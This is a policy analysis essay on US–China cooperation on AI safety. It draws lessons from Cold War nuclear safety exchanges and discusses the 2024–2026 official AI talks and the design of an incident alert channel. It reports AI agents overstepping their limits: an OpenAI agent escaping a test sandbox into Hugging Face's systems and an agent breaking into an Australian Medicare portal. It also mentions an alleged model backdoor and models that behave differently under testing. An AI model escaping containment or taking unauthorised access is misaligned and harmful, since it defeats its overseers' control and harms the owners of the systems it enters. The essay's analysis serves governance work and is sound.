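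A government may also deploy a weapon more widely if the weapon is safer. Most analysts believed that Pakistan kept its warheads separate from its missiles in peacetime. Suppose that a weapon in a guarded store has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of going off without authority, and that assembling it and moving it towards the border raises the chance to 1 in 1,000. If a lock cuts the risk of the deployed weapon to a fifth, the chance is 1 in 5,000, twice what it was in the store. The lock reduces the risk overall only if it cuts the deployed weapon's risk more than tenfold, or if the government would have deployed the weapon anyway. Chinese officials make a similar argument about rules for American patrols.

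Recipients also have reason to be wary. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. They would have struggled to inspect it well enough to rule this out, and having Americans install it would have meant showing them the warhead. Sharing only the general idea avoids both problems because the recipient builds the lock itself.

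The alleged backdoor in Claude has already raised this suspicion about AI. Talks can raise it too. According to former American officials who spoke to Chow for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives Washington a good reason to hold talks, but it also gives Beijing a reason to be cautious about them.

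### How scientists got to know each other, and how they lost touch

The Pugwash conferences began in July 1957, when 22 scientists met in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash. Americans, Soviets and others attended as private individuals, so they could try out ideas that their governments could disown. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser weeks later.

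Pugwash influenced the test ban talks most clearly on underground tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes on the instruments of the time. In London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", which would need no foreign staff. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea and offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. Washington wanted at least seven inspections. The scientists could not resolve that disagreement, and neither could the governments, so the treaty of August 1963 left underground tests out.

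Contact between American and Chinese weapons scientists began with a friendship between Ray Nix, later of Los Alamos, and Yang Fujia, of Fudan University in Shanghai, who had been young researchers in the same Copenhagen physics group in 1964. Yang came to Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1978. Over dinner in Washington in January 1979, Agnew told a Chinese physicist that his field was "defense science", without knowing that the man had led the experiments for China's first bomb. Yang later arranged Agnew's trip to Lop Nur, where he walked through the test tunnels and took home pieces of rock.

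Yang remained the go-between for another 12 years. He brought Yu Min, the designer of China's hydrogen bomb, to Los Alamos in 1988. Four Los Alamos staff and an American intelligence official visited Lop Nur in 1990, a year late because of the killings around Tiananmen Square. When Hecker planned his own visit in 1994, Yang advised him to come as either a scientist or an official, but not both. The weapons academy could receive a scientist itself, but an official would have to go through the military.

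On the visits, the Americans learned things that a safety programme would have needed to know. Hecker and his colleagues concluded that Chinese warheads probably lacked one-point safety, meaning that an accidental detonation of the explosives at a single point might cause a nuclear explosion. The Chinese relied on strict handling rules instead. The Americans also suspected that Russia might by then have helped China with coded locks. If so, Washington's refusal to share the locks had not kept them out of China, and Washington had lost a chance to learn about China's safeguards.

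In July 1994 the State Department authorised a formal programme, but officials from six agencies oversaw every contact. Hecker complains that under this oversight the programme lost the close ties with weapons designers that earlier visits had built. The programme still did useful work. In June 1998 American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting and accounting for nuclear material.

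The programme collapsed the following year. A committee of the US House of Representatives under Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads. The New York Times published the allegations in March 1999, and two days later Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist. Prosecutors held Lee in solitary confinement but never charged him with spying. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. The Cox Report was one cause of the break. Another was the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade that May, after which Beijing suspended arms control talks.

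The main evidence of theft came from a Chinese informant who approached the CIA in 1995, before the programme's first workshops, so the workshops cannot have been the source of the stolen information. Earlier visits could have been, although Hecker argues that Americans underestimate what Chinese scientists achieved on their own. He ran the laboratory during most of the exchanges, so he has a reputation to defend. The spying scandal still ended cooperation on guarding nuclear material, even though that work had little to do with warhead design.

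Some of the contact recovered. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) summarises joint work by Stanford and Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, which it says built on long relationships between scientists. Rivalry has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a Washington non-profit. In July 2026 NTI met Chinese experts at a training centre near Beijing that the US and Chinese governments had opened ten years earlier.

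### Four questions about AI safety research

AI safety research raises the same difficulty, because knowing how to make a system safe can also help someone make it stronger or attack it. To assess this risk, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues ask in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) whether the work would advance the most capable AI overall, help the rival more than one's own side, reveal secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

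Bucknall and colleagues apply these questions to four areas and find two of them less risky. The first is research on verification, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute its developer used. Checking a claim rarely makes the system more capable, although joint work on hardware could expose details of the chips, and a partner might build in a way to fake compliance. To limit these risks, they suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. The second is shared protocols, or written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. These mostly record what both sides already know.

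Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are riskier. Computers bought for safety research can also train dangerous systems. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, often depend on techniques for drawing out its best performance. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", is now built into products. Testing whether a model can attack a power grid would also require knowing how to attack one. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out either area, since tests for false or biased output reveal much less.

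A protocol is safe to share because it contains little that is new, so the safest work may also teach a rival the least. The benefits of cooperating in each area of AI safety still need research. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It suggests that Washington may do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting than to cooperate on technical work. At a Washington event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued for technical exchange as well. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he wanted the two sides to discuss tests for loss of control, and models that may behave differently once they recognise a test.

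The case for Sheehan's position has grown stronger since 2025. The same article cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year. With a gap that small, each side can learn from the other, and sharing a safety technique is less likely to give either a decisive advantage, though it could still help both build more dangerous systems.

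### Sorting AI safety techniques by Ding's test

Ding's distinction adds to the four questions by separating what a document can convey from what only engineers can explain to each other. The sorting below is a judgement, and several techniques involve both kinds of knowledge.

| Technique | What a rival would need | Main risk of explaining it |
|---|---|---|
| Common definition and form for AI incidents | General idea | Very little |
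| Labels that mark media as AI-made | General idea, with a published specification | Forgers can study the design too |
| Training on human ratings of a model's answers | General idea, already public | Makes models more useful for any purpose |
| Tests for models that behave differently when watched | Some of each | Shows where one's own models deceive their testers |
| Sandboxes, closed computer systems for testing agents | Mostly know-how | Shows how an agent could get out |
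| Tests for help with biological or cyber attacks | Know-how | Reveals the dangerous technique itself |
| Protecting a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Know-how, beyond general standards | Shows a thief the defences |

Sandboxing illustrates how hard it is to decide what is safe to share. The basic idea is to run the AI agent on machines with no outside connection, record everything it does, and let a person stop it. Most developers already know this, yet an OpenAI agent reportedly got from a test into Hugging Face's systems. The useful lesson would be exactly how it got out, but an engineer who explained that to a Chinese counterpart would also reveal a weakness in an American company's defences. The engineer could wait until the company had fixed it. The explanation would then still help a rival avoid the same mistake but be less useful to an attacker, unless other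 companies had the same weakness.

The objection that sharing safety technology could lead a rival to deploy AI more widely applies most strongly to training on human ratings. Developers use this training to stop models giving harmful answers, but it also makes them better at following instructions, which is much of the reason chatbots became popular. An army with a more obedient model might well use it for more tasks.

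Two governments that suspect each other should share safety methods and let each side train its own models, much as the Soviet Union could build its own locks for nuclear weapons. The recipient's engineers can read a test procedure or source code line by line, but they cannot check a trained model that way, and it could behave well until a trigger chosen by its makers appeared.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in two ways that affect Ding's argument. Much of the knowledge is already public, and contact between researchers began without governments. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and Bucknall and colleagues find that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. But the newest know-how belongs to competing companies, so a president cannot give away a sandbox owned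 by Anthropic or OpenAI as easily as Kennedy's officials could decide in 1962 to describe a lock their own government owned.

### What the unofficial AI dialogues have produced

The longest-running US–China Track 2 dialogue on AI (meetings of experts without official authority) is between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing. It has held 14 rounds since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Its publications include project reports and three reports on terminology.

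In Munich in February 2024, the Chinese and American teams discussed the first six terms in their terminology work, among them "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published and did not try to agree on shared ones. The comparison is useful because it shows officials in advance where Chinese and American sentences that look alike mean different things.

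By early 2024, members of the dialogue had also agreed that humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision.

No official on either side seems to have confirmed using the expert dialogue's work. Tech Policy Press writes that the dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the governments' first AI meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, and Brookings described preparing the way for official talks as one of the dialogue's aims. But the Biden administration had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Washington did not need the dialogue to suggest it. The dialogue may have shown that China would accept the same words, which would be a smaller but real contribution.

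The Geneva meeting suggests that the expert dialogue had little influence on the two governments. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the dialogue and once handled China policy at the White House, called the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). The governments arrived expecting different agendas, even though experts from both countries had been meeting for more than four years and might have warned them.

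Even if officials did use the work, that would be hard to confirm. R. David Edelman, another former White House official in the dialogue, says on the podcast that governments have "total deniability" over what Track 2 produces. He adds that officials don't have time to spend 100 hours on a dialogue themselves, so they rely on outsiders to look for possible agreements. This account is plausible, but it comes from two members describing the value of their own project.

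In an essay written before the May 2026 summit, Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre urged the two countries to strengthen communication on major AI incidents. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for this. Again, the timing is consistent with influence, but so many people had already proposed a channel that nobody can trace the idea to a single meeting.

Other groups work alongside this one. According to DefenseScoop (2024), a closed meeting in Thailand in May 2024 was to cover autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command. Chinese and Western academics in the International Dialogues on AI Safety have recommended research on verification. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of an eighth round of talks, held in Beijing that October between former officials and experts from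 universities, think tanks and industry.

Most of these meetings can pass on general ideas but not much know-how, by Ding's test. The members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are mainly specialists in security and policy, while the people who know how an AI agent escapes a sandbox work for AI companies. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the official talks be a modest exchange of technical best practices instead of a negotiation, with technical experts in both delegations. Xiao suggests a joint technical working group that meets regularly, which is closer to what the American and Russian laboratories had.

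Such a group would start from a poor position. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they need to be able to talk without fearing that it will cause problems for their future travel or their employers. She recommends meeting online or in third countries. Chinese-born scientists in the United States have a particular reason to be cautious, given how Lee was treated.

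Beijing's permission may matter more now than it did in the 1990s. Hecker found in 1994 that the head of China's nuclear weapons academy could approve foreign visits and scientific cooperation on his own authority. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said at the October 2026 event that for AI "it matters to have that kind of green light from the top".

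## The official US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Chan thinks contacts on AI need permission from the top, and Xi Jinping and two American presidents have given it. In November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about the risks of advanced AI. Officials have since held two sessions that Beijing or Washington called AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. The two countries' leaders also discussed AI in Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen.

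### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, with support from technology agencies. Beijing treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had once used climate talks. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a matter of national security.

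Afterwards each government published its own account. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI governance. Neither announced a second meeting.

Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Beijing agreed to this about six months after Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia in May to make a similar statement. The statement covers only the decision itself, so an AI system could still analyse the satellite data and report, with 95% confidence, that missiles were on their way. The president would keep control of the decision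 but might have ten minutes to make it and no independent way to check the report.

Neither government can inspect the other's nuclear command system to verify that it is keeping this promise. But neither has much reason to break it, since few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war.

### From Beijing to New York, 2026

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and more than a year passed before his government took up official talks on AI. According to Fudan University scholars, The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026, a week before Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, that the two governments were considering a dialogue led by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said on 19 May, after the summit, that Trump and Xi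 had agreed to hold a dialogue. The spokesperson gave no date or agenda. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, points out that nobody signed anything on AI in Beijing, and that the American chips licensed for sale to China were still not moving four months later.

Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that American and Chinese officials planned to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the upper hand. A simpler explanation is that American AI systems had caused trouble that summer, including the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face.

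On 20 September 2026, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. They discussed tariffs and then AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, which were in their eighth round.

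Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal. Bessent told CNBC that he wanted the two sides to reach an understanding on the main dangers, such as AI agents that get out of control and attacks by non-state groups. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* quotes him blaming OpenAI's management, not "a swarm of agents", for what happened at Hugging Face. A government that holds companies responsible for AI accidents has less to be embarrassed about when it reports them to the other government.

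### Two texts for one agreement

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then published separate lists of what the leaders had agreed. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh of eight items.

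| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

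The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. Beijing did not use the new term in its own list.

For now the difference does little harm, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But researchers normally use the word for AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. A later American government could return to that meaning and argue that it need not report an incident involving one of today's hacking agents because it is not an "SI incident", an argument that China's wording does not allow Beijing to make.

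The Chinese word for "incident" is also a good sign. A caption accompanying Abiri's (2026) article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, describes the channel as one for AI-related *shijian*, the broader of the two possible words. If the governments also use *shijian*, criminal misuse will count as an incident.

The promise to "exchange views" lets each side raise any topic and obliges neither to do anything afterwards. Beijing can treat access to advanced chips as one of AI's benefits and complain that Washington is withholding it, and Washington can listen without changing anything.

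The lack of a definition of "incident" is more serious. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knows which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent's proposal covered threats to national security, but neither government put that limit in its list. If a Chinese fraud ring used an AI system to empty thousands of American bank accounts, Washington might expect a call, but Beijing could honestly say it never thought of fraud as an incident. A government can also use this vagueness as an excuse not to report something embarrassing.

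The two lists resemble the parallel announcements of 1955 on returning civilians, and they have the same weakness, a commitment with no date. The governments gave a month for their next exchange but no date for opening the channel.

The two governments did negotiate some words closely. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship built on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, both governments were using "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". When Beijing asks for respect, it often means that others should not interfere over Taiwan and its other core interests, so Beijing probably wanted the extra word.

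Beijing's list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, to be concluded "as soon as possible". This is separate from the AI channel, and an AI system's attack on a military network could fall under either.

### Why trade negotiators run the talks

Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, but in 2026 Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He, China's vice-premier for economic affairs, took over. The most likely reason is that the trade talks were the part of the relationship that worked. Bessent and He met regularly, and both could speak for their presidents. Trump had also cut the staff of the National Security Council, which had helped lead the American side in Geneva.

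The arrangement has worked quickly. Bessent proposed the alert system on a Sunday, and both governments had announced it by the following Saturday. He Lifeng also outranks the foreign ministry officials who went to Geneva, and can get answers from several ministries at once. The two sides already have reasons to keep meeting, because they have agreed to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and their trade war truce needs regular renewal.

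The main risk is linkage, in which Beijing suspends the AI channel to win concessions on other issues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing would lose 2 points by suspending the channel and would have a one in four chance of winning a concession. If the concession is worth 4 points, the expected gain is 1, so Beijing keeps the channel. But trade negotiators can also bargain over chips. If looser chip controls are worth 12 points, the expected gain is 3, so Beijing does better by suspending the channel.

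The trade talks can also protect the AI channel. If suspending the channel would also end tariff talks worth another 5 points, Beijing would lose 7 points and would do better to stay. This protection lasts only while the tariff talks are worth something to Beijing. If the truce collapsed, the channel would lose its protection when relations were worst and a misread AI incident most dangerous.

Another problem is that trade officials, though they can arrange a telephone line, cannot judge whether an AI agent escaped through a fault or on someone's orders, and cannot commit the armed forces. MacCarthy and Schonander propose putting technical experts in both delegations, which would deal with the lack of technical judgment.

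### Minimum guardrails in Shenzhen

Trump accepted the channel while rejecting international rules on AI. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would not accept any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Two days later, hours before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Xi then stood next to him and called for AI that is "always under human control". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) compares the two statements and concludes that the administration's public and private positions do not fully match.

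Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). A warning line between Washington and Beijing is compatible with that position because it leaves each government free to develop whatever it wants. It is a promise to warn, and Trump has so far refused anything like a promise to hold back.

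Two AI executives wanted more. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build a global alert system and ways to verify each other's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Of these proposals, the US and China took up only the alert system, and limited it to their two countries.

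In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, which neither had mentioned in September. He also said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

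Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC that they had discussed super intelligence and that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails". Asked about the word "minimum", he said they "didn't get into the definition". The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Undefined guardrails are compatible with that position, and they give officials on either side very little to work from.

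Bessent gave the more specific account on CNBC the next day, saying that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". A moment later he rephrased this as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both quotes are from the Reuters story *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

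A warship's defensive gun can be set to fire on incoming missiles by itself, because a sailor would be too slow. The first version would seem to forbid this, while the second would allow it, since shooting down one missile is not a major operation. Bessent's wording is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, because it calls for a human to be "involved", where Biden and Xi spoke of "control". An officer who approves a list of 200 targets in two minutes could count as involved while having little control over the decisions.

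A treasury secretary's televised recollection of a conversation is weaker evidence of a commitment than the Lima sentence, which both governments published. If the two presidents did agree to something like such a commitment, the useful next step would be to define "major" in one sentence, in English and Chinese.

### Chips and copying

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China. The new measures cover chips in data centres outside China, where a Chinese company that cannot buy a chip could still rent time on one. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was building its own.

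China Daily complained in an editorial on 12 November that Washington's words contradicted its actions, because it urged cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Bessent would answer that cooperation and restrictions go together. He argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks. Chinese commentators reply that tighter controls only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

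Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington, and that he did not get them. The AI agreement went ahead anyway, and so did the Shenzhen meeting after the new restrictions. In August 2022, by contrast, Beijing cancelled several sets of talks within days of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The difference suggests that Beijing now sees more to lose from a break. But Xi also had an interest in the APEC summit going smoothly because he was hosting it, and a dispute over chips, unlike a visit to Taiwan, does not bear on China's claim to the island.

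Chip export controls are a bigger obstacle to agreements limiting AI than to agreements on sharing warnings. A government can report an accident whatever chips it has. But it is unlikely to agree to stop at a level of capability that its rival has already passed with better chips, since that would make the rival's lead permanent.

The dispute over copying concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. *China taps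 US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A distilled model can pick up the original's abilities without its safeguards, so Washington can present copying as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. The accusation of copying also makes Bessent's exchange of testing methods harder. A company that believes its competitors are harvesting its model's answers will not want their engineers to probe that model, even for safety testing. The two governments could still compare written test procedures without access to each other's models.

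In November, Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia after The New York Times reported that he had had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that any company secrets were compromised. Bessent said the matter did not come up between Trump and Xi. The omission was notable because accusations of spying had helped end the cooperation between nuclear laboratories in 1999, though the 2026 talks had not yet produced any cooperation.

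### Whether to hold the talks at all

There is suspicion of the talks in both countries, and each side has suspected that talk of AI safety was a way to slow it down. Trump dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese state media described Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to give the United States the advantage, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

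The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that the United States should talk to China but sign nothing. One reasonable argument for this is that journalists, courts and opposition politicians can hold an American government to what it has signed, while nobody in China can do the same to Beijing. Another is that the country with the stronger models would give up more under any joint limit. But an unsigned understanding is easy to walk away from, as the Americans held in China after 1955 discovered. The Trump administration is doing roughly what R Street recommends, so the disagreement is largely theoretical for now.

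Supporters expect more from the process than from any one meeting. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) wrote after the Beijing summit that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising and that AI now had a place in a more practical dialogue. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) conceded that the September summit brought no major breakthrough, but they valued working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. Specialists on US–China technology in DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were more guarded about the promise of the new channels. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has called for technical exchange, wants the talks to go into detail that trade negotiators could not supply.

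Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is a sensible subject and overlaps with the testing practices Bessent mentioned, but it would require a bigger change from Washington than from Beijing. China already requires companies to register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public, while Trump opposes strong regulation of any kind.

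Since 2024, the two governments have agreed only to things that each would probably do in its own interest, so critics can fairly say that these promises change nothing. But a promise to warn largely enforces itself, provided each side has someone to call and both agree on what warrants a call. The two governments have promised a contact but have not settled what warrants a call. The critics' objection would be much stronger against "minimum guardrails" if that phrase came to mean a limit on what companies may build.

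### The November exchange and Miami

It is unclear whether officials held the exchange promised for November. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and how to communicate about incidents. On 10 November he said the leaders' meeting there would advance the new dialogue, and Trump and Xi discussed the subject on the 19th. On 24 November the caption with Abiri's article still described the dialogue session as set for that month. But neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December.

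The two September lists word the timing of the AI Dialogue differently. The American list says "by November", and the South Korean news agency Yonhap, in a report carried by The Korea Times, took this to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading Washington has kept its promise, since the presidents exchanged views on the risks. Beijing's list puts the next exchange of the AI Dialogue "in November", which fits a meeting of officials better. If officials did not meet, the dialogue narrowly missed its first deadline. The channel had no deadline, and neither government appears to have said that it is working.

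Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to deal there with the tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The September talks extended the truce by only two months, from 10 November.

As host, the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI in Miami is likely to come from the two presidents rather than the summit's joint text. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that both sides may prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. AI would then come after tariffs and soybeans on the agenda, and the incident channel would still depend on a truce with less than a month left.

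## Warning a hostile government of an AI incident

Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents, but neither has published what a message on it should say. An official who receives one will want to know what happened, how sure the sender is, whether it is still happening and whom to call back. Someone on the sending side must first decide that the event is worth reporting. For nuclear accidents, governments have written down a duty to report, in a US–Soviet agreement of 1971 and an international convention of 1986.

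### What the two nuclear agreements require

Under the 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union must notify each other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Because this includes unexplained incidents, a government must give notice even if it does not yet know the cause. The government that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless. Each side must also notify the other if its missile warning system detects unidentified objects that could create the same risk, so the duty applies even to a government that fears it is under attack.

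The agreement does not list what a notice should contain, and each government judges for itself whether an event is risky enough to report. A government that has just embarrassed itself can easily conclude that there was no real risk. On 9 November 1979, a training exercise ended up on the live computers of the American air defence command and showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers found the mistake within minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off. Moscow appears to have learned of it from the press, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Jimmy Carter.

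The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April that year. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, radiation on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away, and Moscow made a short announcement that evening. Governments adopted the convention five months after the accident. It requires a state to notify, directly or through the IAEA, any country that may be affected by a release of radioactive material. Governments without diplomatic relations can therefore use it. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but do not have to.

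| | 1971 agreement | 1986 convention | A possible AI alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Possible detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war | Release that may cross a border and matter for safety there | An AI system has, or may have, entered important systems abroad without permission |
| First facts | No list | Time, place, type of accident, facility | Time, systems reached, way in, network addresses used |
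| Confidence | Covers unexplained incidents | Cause "assumed or established" | What the logs show, kept apart from what engineers infer |
| Containment | Make the weapon harmless | Protective measures taken or planned | Whether the system has stopped, what it left behind, how to remove it |
| Contact point | Mainly the hotline | National contact points, open at all hours | A duty officer, with an engineer from the company |
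| Reply | Either side may ask for information | Sender must answer questions promptly | Receipt within an hour, then what the victim has found |

The threshold for a warning is the hardest part to define for AI. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a draft design from the think tank IAPS, Karson and Koh would limit the channel to sudden events in which an AI system endangers life or property and the danger requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems and would handle hostile acts by either government outside the channel. A strict reading would exclude an incident like the one in Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a government health portal and apparently damaged nothing.

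*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, applied in order, beginning with whether AI was a cause. That order suits a review better than a warning, because in the first hours the sender may not know whether an AI agent or a person did the damage. The World Health Organization's rules on outbreaks avoid this problem because a government need not know the cause before reporting. It answers four questions, including whether the outbreak is unusual and whether it could spread abroad, and must report within 24 hours if any two answers are yes.

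A low threshold would produce more messages, which is mostly an advantage. Karson and Koh want the two sides to use the channel regularly outside emergencies, and minor incidents would give officers real cases to practise on. To keep officers from ignoring messages because there are so many, the sender could phone about urgent cases and put the rest in a weekly email.

### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

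Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. Its task was to find how much governments spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of press reports and OpenAI's own account. The Australian government did not learn of the break-in until September, although Australia and the United States are close allies.

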